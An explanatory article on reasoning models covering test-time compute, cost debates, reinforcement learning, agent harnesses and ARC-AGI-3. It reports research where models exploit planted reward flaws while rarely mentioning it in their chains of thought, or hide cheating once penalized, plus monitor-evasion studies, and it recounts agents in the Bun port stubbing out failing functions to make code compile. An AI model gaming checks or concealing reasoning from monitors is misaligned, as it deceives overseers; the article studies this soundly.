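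A month before o1 appeared, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared more thinking with a bigger model in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). They gave a small Google model extra compute on mathematics problems, either to revise its answers or to search among many candidate answers with a verifier. On problems it could already sometimes solve, the small model beat one about 14 times its size for the same total compute. On the hardest problems, extra thinking hardly helped, and the larger model was a better use of the compute. Adjusting the method to each problem's difficulty also made test-time compute about four times as efficient as best-of-n sampling.

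Current models let users set the effort level. For Claude Fable 5.2, the last step up in effort adds only three points on the Artificial Analysis index, but more effort can produce a far larger gain on a single task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested an agent on five software bugs at several effort levels and calculated costs at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model. Given only the original bug report, the agent fixed a bug in Astropy, a library used by astronomers, 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at both high and maximum effort.

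On four of the five tasks, however, the agent succeeded nearly every time at any effort level, so more thinking could add little. Even on the Astropy bug, better instructions worked as well as more thinking, with a success rate of 99.6% across ten more-structured descriptions of the task. Five tasks are too few to give a general curve, but they illustrate why an average gain across a benchmark is a poor guide to whether a given job needs the highest setting.

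### When longer thinking stops helping

Reasoning models can waste computation on easy questions. This is called overthinking, and it adds time and expense but usually doesn't change the answer. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), Xingyu Chen and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Chinese reasoning model, worked out the sum in the title more than a dozen times in one response, even though its first solution was correct.

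Sometimes extra thinking makes the answer worse. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues designed tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). One question describes an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant statement such as a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is two, but the longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to use the irrelevant number in their calculation. OpenAI's models were less easily distracted, but when a question resembled a famous puzzle and was actually simpler, they tended to apply the puzzle's solution anyway.

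In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. They started with the sensible guess that hours of study matter most, but with longer reasoning, some shifted towards features less related to grades. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. The tasks were designed to provoke errors and the models are now more than a year old, so we can't tell from these results how often this happens in ordinary use, but they do show that more thinking can make answers worse.

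Agents reach a limit too. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, plotted performance against the cost of the tokens used. Every agent in its chart improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while human performance kept rising roughly in line with pay.

### Does the chain show how the model reached its answer?

Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer, whether or not the chain of thought shows how the model reached it, so the chain can look like a record of the model's reasoning without being one. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer.

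In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

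In a second, more worrying experiment, Anthropic trained a model in settings where a planted flaw let it earn the reward with a wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings it mentioned doing so in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time. Someone relying on the chain to catch cheating in those settings would have missed nearly all of it.

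The main reply is that these hints were too easy. A model can copy a suggested answer without writing out any reasoning. METR repeated the experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), using hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. Their written reasoning then nearly always showed that they were using the hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025).

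This fits the theory of why chains of thought help. When a problem needs more sequential steps than the model's layers provide, some of the work has to appear in the text. A chain is therefore better evidence about a long, difficult plan than about a simple bias. But it becomes weaker evidence as models learn to do more without writing it down, and the text may be hard for a person to understand.

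Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its behavior. OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a model penalized for writing about cheating kept cheating but stopped writing about it. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI doesn't show users the full chains of thought, so outsiders can do little to judge how much harder it is.

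### Toby Ord's argument about cost

Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over all their users, but they pay for test-time compute with every answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this makes much of the recent progress more expensive than it looks.

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumes was its starting point. The paper first estimates how much better the reasoning model is when both models write answers of the same length, then attributes the rest of the improvement to writing more.

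| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics contest) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains were up to 30 times as long, so each answer cost about 30 times as much. The table gives a fair idea of who pays for the improvement but is a poor guide to its cause. Ord accepts that longer chains helped because reinforcement learning had taught the model to use them. He also had data on only one pair of models.

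Ord went further in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) and argued that reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. Its slope in the o1 charts is about half that of test-time compute, so matching the effect of 100 times more test-time compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If he is right, future progress will depend on ever longer and more expensive answers.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord measured agents' costs per hour of human working time, using costs he read off METR's chart in December 2025. A model that spends $20 on a job that takes a person two hours costs $10 per hour, however long the model takes. Human engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their cheapest point, the agents ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. But costs rose steeply near the limit of what each agent could do. GPT-5 went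 from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, half of which it failed.

Ord warns that METR estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, so the true figures could be several times lower. The rise for Grok 4, from $0.40 to $13, doesn't depend on those estimates.

### Epoch AI's reply and the price data

Epoch AI accepted much of this in February 2026, including that harder tasks often need more steps and therefore longer outputs. Its main objection was that the cost falls over time. Developers can distil a larger model's reasoning into a smaller one, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on better chips. To score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each token cost more,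 but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months.

Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch AI noted that this estimate might overstate the fall in practice, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work. It also considered a few points on charts without numbers too little evidence for the 10,000-fold figure, and pointed to a newer training method with more than twice the slope of GRPO.

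In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token prices with the number of tokens models used on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, and they attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms. But the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year over the same period.

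Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant price. On GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast with the price held fixed. On AIME and a software benchmark, holding it fixed made much less difference. The AIME result can be reconciled with Ord's 92% for a mock AIME because he compared short and long answers from models released within months of each other, while Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over a year and a half. A gain that first requires a long chain of reasoning can become cheap as later models learn to achieve it with a shorter one.

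The newest estimate is less encouraging for buyers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, took list prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026 and used benchmark scores to adjust them for ability. The price of a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Existing models hardly got cheaper, and most of the fall came when developers released better models at similar prices. Two months accounted for half of the fall. Zhu's price index did not fall from January to July 2026.

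| Source | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of reaching a given benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80–90% |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost of completing tasks | Since 2023 | 92% (13-fold) |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% |
| Zhu | List price per token of the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |

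The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while most of the faster estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Price per token also leaves out the savings when a newer model needs fewer tokens, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. That doesn't refute Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because Zhu had the necessary token counts for only 14 of the 87 models behind that figure, all from a single measurement in summer 2026.

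The length of the reasoning chain accounts for only part of an agent's cost. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the text the agent wrote at low effort made up 3.6% of all tokens but 54% of the cost. Most of the other tokens were earlier text that the model reread at each step, which providers charge for at a much lower rate. This rereading made up 27% of the cost at low effort and 38% at maximum effort.

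Ord's argument therefore holds best when an ability first appears, and Epoch AI's holds best a year or two later. How long an ability stays expensive also depends on the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a 4.6-fold one-year increase in the capacity to run agents. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns that demand could still outgrow supply, which would raise the price of the best models while everyday users move to smaller ones.

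## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or draw out existing ones?

Reinforcement learning raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 15.6% to 77.9%. This may be what researchers call elicitation, where the base model could already write correct solutions, but only rarely, and training made them common. Or training may have taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

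If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the base model already has, the base model should solve the same problems by the same methods when given enough attempts, and the gains from training should stop at a limit set by pretraining. If it teaches new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails no matter how many attempts it gets, and more training should increase the number of such problems.

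### Counting attempts with pass@k

The usual test compares the two models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A model that usually fails on a single attempt may therefore still be able to solve the problem.

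Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a benchmark, and the model that is better at one attempt can be worse at 64. This example has only two problems:

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 5% | 5% | 96% |
| Trained | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training has made the model six times as accurate on average, but it can no longer solve problem B.

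### The case for elicitation

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

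In one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them, although Yue and colleagues checked only two problems.

By contrast, a small model distilled from R1's written reasoning beat its base model however many attempts each was given. The teacher's text can contain methods that the student would never have found, whereas in reinforcement learning the model learns only from its own attempts.

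*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, cites a formal version of this argument, in which this family of algorithms can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer, because there is nothing to reward. But a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so a correct answer is almost never impossible. The practical question is how rare it can be before training fails to find it.

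### Objections to the test

One objection is that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

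Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning to be correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME even at 1,024 attempts. Lucky guesses therefore seem to explain part of why base models catch up in mathematics, but any estimate of how much they explain depends on how accurately the other model judged the reasoning.

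Even hundreds of attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has only a 23% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in 20, it will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so an ability that was already there but rarely showed looks new. Likewise, if training makes successes rarer, the model can seem to have lost an ability.

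Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 hours of chip time, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues' *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed however many attempts it was given. The largest gains came where the starting model was weakest. But the starting model had already been distilled from R1, so the experiment shows what long training adds to a small reasoning model rather than to a plain base model.

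### What the experiments of 2026 found

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning sometimes narrowed the range of problems a model could solve and sometimes widened it. The study trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most tasks, and especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as in the earlier study. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark. So the data, the task and the base model all affect whether training widens or narrows the range.

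Cheng and colleagues also had a language model sort the solutions to 240 questions by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster. Sixteen answers are a small sample, though, and a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them.

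The most precise experiment measured how many of the trained model's token choices are needed to get its gain in accuracy. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems. At each step, the software compared the two models' most likely next tokens. The base model wrote the next token unless they differed, in which case the software used the trained model's choice. Using the trained model's choice for only about 4% of tokens recovered about 90% of the gain.

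| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Base with 4% of tokens from the trained model | 19.0% | 67.5% |

The trained model opened its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain from training. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed places cut its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The benefit seems to depend on checking at the right moment.

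At 256 attempts, the combined model's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that a model can keep useful decisions without the usual loss of variety, but not that the combined model can solve problems the base model can't.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to continued training on questions the model already answers well. Updating the model only on questions it had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The trained model also solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The falling pass@256 in other studies may therefore reflect the choice of training questions more than a limit of reinforcement learning.

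*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), however, reports that training changed which answers a model produced but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This supports the view that reinforcement learning draws out existing abilities in arithmetic, which is common in base models' training data, but it can't settle the question for long plans or unfamiliar puzzles.

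### Where the two sides still disagree

Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete all 20 about once in a million attempts, so the full solution is out of reach in practice. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it would succeed about 12% of the time, even though none of the individual steps is new to it.

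Supporters of elicitation can point out that every step was already in the base model, while their opponents can reply that no user will pay for a million attempts. The two sides disagree about the 4% result in a similar way. Supporters can stress that the base model wrote nearly all of each successful answer, and opponents that it made the wrong choice at the points that mattered. Even the BoxNet result doesn't settle the dispute, because Cheng and colleagues prove that making rare methods more common can raise pass@1024 without adding any new method.

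On the mathematics and programming tasks in these studies, most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from drawing out abilities the base model already had. The evidence for new abilities is strongest on tasks where the base model almost always fails, and most of that evidence shows the model combining existing skills in new ways.

### How gains grow with more training

If training runs into a limit, its gains should flatten as developers spend more. Khatri and colleagues measured this at Meta in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Their formula gives the share of test questions a model answers correctly, R, after an amount of training compute, C:

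R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

- R₀ is the score at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the score that training approaches but never passes.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the score rises.

The formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. For example, a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 10,000 hours and a B of 2, reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 52% after 20,000, 57.6% after 40,000 and 59.4% after 80,000. Each doubling takes twice as much extra compute as the one before and adds less than half as many points.

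The formula predicted real training runs well. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the next 50,000 hours closely followed the prediction. Several changes raised the ceiling:

- A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.
- Longer chains of thought slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, as did larger batches of questions.
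- More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one setup, though it made little difference once the researchers had improved the rest of the method.
- A better loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the parameters, also helped.

Other choices mainly changed how fast the model improved. These included the order of the questions, how the program averaged over attempts, and whether it divided advantages by the standard deviation, the step that Dr. GRPO removes. The ceiling applies to one model with one set of training questions, so it isn't a general limit on reinforcement learning.

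Later studies differ on the shape of the curve. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then nearly doubled the training. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on code flattened out. They also cite Meta's April 2026 report on its Muse Spark model, whose training scores rose in a straight line. A straight line doesn't rule out a ceiling, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight.

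For agents, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each doubling in size eliminated about 19% of the error that training could still remove, and more varied training data helped more than a larger model. The leading companies' models are probably much larger, and the study did not test whether the pattern holds above 32 billion.

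### Does training on mathematics help with anything else?

Automatic checks are easiest to write for mathematics and code, so the value of reasoning models in other areas depends partly on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks outside the training set. Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics training always improved performance in mathematics but had mixed effects on other tasks. On many of those tasks, the same training improved one of the two models, Qwen and Gemma, and made the other worse. The improvement on BoxNet shows that transfer to planning is possible, but Gemma's pass@1 on the same puzzle fell.

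They explain this by saying that training favours methods that work across many of the training questions. If mathematics problems reward finding a neat formula, the model may start looking for formulas in a puzzle that requires trying every option. Transfer then depends on whether the new task needs methods that training has strengthened or suppressed. Imitation was riskier, as Gemma became worse on every task outside mathematics after it was trained to imitate worked solutions from a larger Qwen model.

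Training R1 directly on writing and other general requests improved its responses to them much more than training it on reasoning questions did. Its AlpacaEval score rose by 5.7 points after reinforcement learning on reasoning questions and by 25.5 points in the final stage, which also rewarded helpfulness.

Law is harder to assess because a legal argument has no answer key. In early 2025, Epoch AI thought reasoning models could greatly improve legal writing, since readers can recognise a good argument even when they can't prove it correct. It expected slower progress in work such as video editing, where feedback is expensive and much of the skill isn't written down. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still describes reliable rewards for such work as an open problem.

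### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

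Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on the medium ones. Accuracy fell to zero for both on the hardest puzzles. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy reached zero, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, more than the models had room to write out. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves instead, the models did well. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed in Apple's tests had no solution. Lawsen later said he had written the reply as a joke and it contained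 mistakes, but the objection about the river crossings was correct.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the two disputed tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the researchers used only solvable versions. But they still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, even when they could work through it a few moves at a time. Apple had found a real weakness in how the models carry out long procedures, but had not shown that they couldn't reason.

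A 2026 agent can avoid that weakness by writing a short program and running it. Apple's puzzles did not become a standard benchmark, and ARC-AGI-3 is the closest current test. GPT-6.2 Astra's high scores there show that a leading model can solve unfamiliar puzzles whose rules it has to work out, but they don't measure how many moves it could make without tools before making an error.

### Why the base model matters

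If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities learned in pretraining, developers will eventually need better base models to keep making progress, because more reinforcement learning would bring each model closer to its limit without raising that limit. If reinforcement learning can build new abilities, developers could go further with the base models they have, provided they find suitable questions and rewards.

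The base model matters a great deal whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or draws out existing ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared models with different amounts of pretraining and found that those better at predicting text also scored higher after reinforcement learning. The correlation between prediction error and final score was between −0.93 and −0.99, and it was strongest after the most reinforcement learning, so the extra training did not make up for a weaker base model.

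Yue and colleagues suggest that models might exceed the limit by learning from repeated interaction with an environment. An agent that runs a program or searches a database gets information its base model never contained, and can learn from attempts the model could not have produced by reasoning alone.

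## How does a reasoning model carry out a task as an agent?

A language model can only write text. To carry out a task, it writes a request such as "run the tests", and the harness runs them and returns the output to the model as text. An agent repeats this exchange, sometimes thousands of times, until the task is finished or something stops it.

### The agent loop

The core of a harness fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

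```
context = instructions + list of tools + task
repeat:
    reply = model(context)            (reasoning, then a tool call or a final answer)
    add reply to context
    if reply has no tool call: stop
    result = run the tool call
    add result to context
    if the success check passes: stop
    if the turns, tokens or money run out: stop
```

The context is all the text the model receives when it writes its next reply. A tool call is a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as `read_file("reminders.py")`. The harness recognizes the format, checks that the user has allowed the action, carries it out and adds the output to the context. Each pass through the loop is one turn.

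The model's parameters don't change during the task, so the context is its only record of what has happened. If the harness drops something from the context, the model can't use it again unless it was saved elsewhere.

Many jobs have no automatic success check. For these, the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, which means only that the model has treated the job as finished, perhaps wrongly.

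### A software repair in five turns

Suppose a clinic's software is meant to email patients a reminder at the same clock time on the day before their appointment. In one test, the appointment is at 9:00 on Sunday 29 March 2026, the morning the clocks go forward in Britain, so the reminder should go out at 9:00 on Saturday. The software schedules it for 8:00 instead. A programmer asks an agent to fix the bug.

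1. The agent runs all the tests. One fails, with the message "expected 9:00, got 8:00".
2. It searches for the function that schedules reminders and opens the file. The function subtracts 24 hours from the appointment time. In its reasoning, the model works out that only 23 hours separate 9:00 on Saturday from 9:00 on Sunday that weekend.
3. It changes the function to subtract one calendar day and reruns the test. The test fails again with the same message.
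4. An identical result suggests that the edit changed nothing, so the agent prints the appointment time as the database stores it. The time is 8:00 in UTC, the international standard time, which never changes for summer. In UTC a calendar day is always 24 hours.
5. The agent edits the function to convert the time to the clinic's local time, subtract one calendar day and convert back. It runs all the tests again and they pass.

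The model then writes a summary of the change without a tool call, and the loop ends. The first fix was reasonable but was based on a false assumption about the database. The agent recovered because the failed result stayed in the context, where the model could compare it with the earlier one.

### Where the loop came from

The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". Earlier methods had mostly used language models for one or the other. ReAct added written thoughts to the list of actions a model could choose from. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the context and can guide the next action. ReAct worked through prompting. People wrote out a few example tasks with alternating thoughts and actions, and the model continued in the same style.

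Later researchers disputed why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested it on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, and found that the models did well because the examples in their prompts closely resembled the test tasks, not because they alternated thoughts with actions. Changes as small as swapping in synonyms could worsen their performance.

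That criticism applies to prompting with examples. *ReAct* proposed combining the method with reinforcement learning, and current agents get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. They use the same loop without needing a worked example of a similar task in the prompt.

### What longer tasks need

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The clinic repair would fit easily, but a job that runs for days would not. Harnesses handle longer jobs by compaction, in which the model summarizes the history before the window fills up and continues from the summary. Anything the summary leaves out is lost from the window, so agents also keep notes in files they can reopen later.

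Long jobs also need regular checks, because an early mistake can spoil hours of later work. A harness can give parts of the job to sub-agents that work at the same time, each with its own context, so that none has to keep track of the whole project.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that used notes, tests and sub-agents on a large scale. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. He wrote it in Zig, where programmers release memory by hand. Forgetting to do so, or doing it twice, had caused many leaks and crashes. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought a rewrite would take three engineers about a year.

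In May 2026 Sumner did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it employs him and had bought Bun the previous December.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. The model wrote the conclusions in a file called PORTING.md. Agents then examined every data field in the program and recorded in a second file how long its memory had to last. These two files gave every later agent the same instructions. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

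About 50 workflows did the work, each a loop that assigned tasks to agents. One agent wrote the code, two reviewed it for mistakes and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found a bug in code that had compiled without errors. The code gave a block of memory to another library to close later, then released the block itself, so the library would have used memory that was no longer valid and released it a second time.

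The first run on all the files went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the project, and some ran commands that hid or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the work among four copies of the project with 16 agents each, so up to 64 agents worked at once.

When later told to get all the code to compile, some agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. For most of the 11 days, he read the output and changed the workflow when something went wrong, instead of correcting the code by hand.

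The agents worked from compiler errors and failing tests. Once all the code was written, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the agents. After fixing those, the agents turned to Bun's test suite, which has about 60,000 tests on Linux. In the first two days of full automated testing, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all platforms.

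The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. About 92% of the tokens were earlier text that the models reread from a cache.

The port passed every test, but Sumner counts 19 new bugs, all since fixed. Most were in code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, while the Rust equivalent removes it from the released program. One such check also updated a list that the program needed, so a feature that worked in testing broke for users.

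The new version is in wide use. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy.

The port suited agents unusually well because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do. The tests were also written in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. Most software projects start with neither advantage. Anthropic reports that its developers used the same tools to move 10 code packages to new languages in a month, but those jobs also had an existing program to copy.

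### How much the harness matters: ARC-AGI-3

The clearest measurement of a harness's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of interactive puzzles. Each puzzle is a small turn-based game without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so an agent that stumbles on a solution after thousands of moves gets a low score.

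ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for the same model in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
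| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Running Astra in the adapter also cost less at every effort level. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter and took less than a third of the time.

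The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, keeps the notes a model writes but not its private reasoning. The adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which keep the private reasoning from one move to the next and compact long histories.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the problem in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth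 as many output tokens. OpenAI introduced the two settings one after the other but reports a score only for both together.

OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its products use them and its models are trained with them. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal harness compares companies more fairly, and that a truly general system should be able to manage with its own notes. Both scores are useful, but the adapter score is more useful for choosing a product because the test conditions behind it are closer to how the product will run.

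Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain that the harness doesn't explain.

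Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels when run at maximum effort in the adapter. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that the result shows artificial general intelligence.

### Reinforcement learning over many turns

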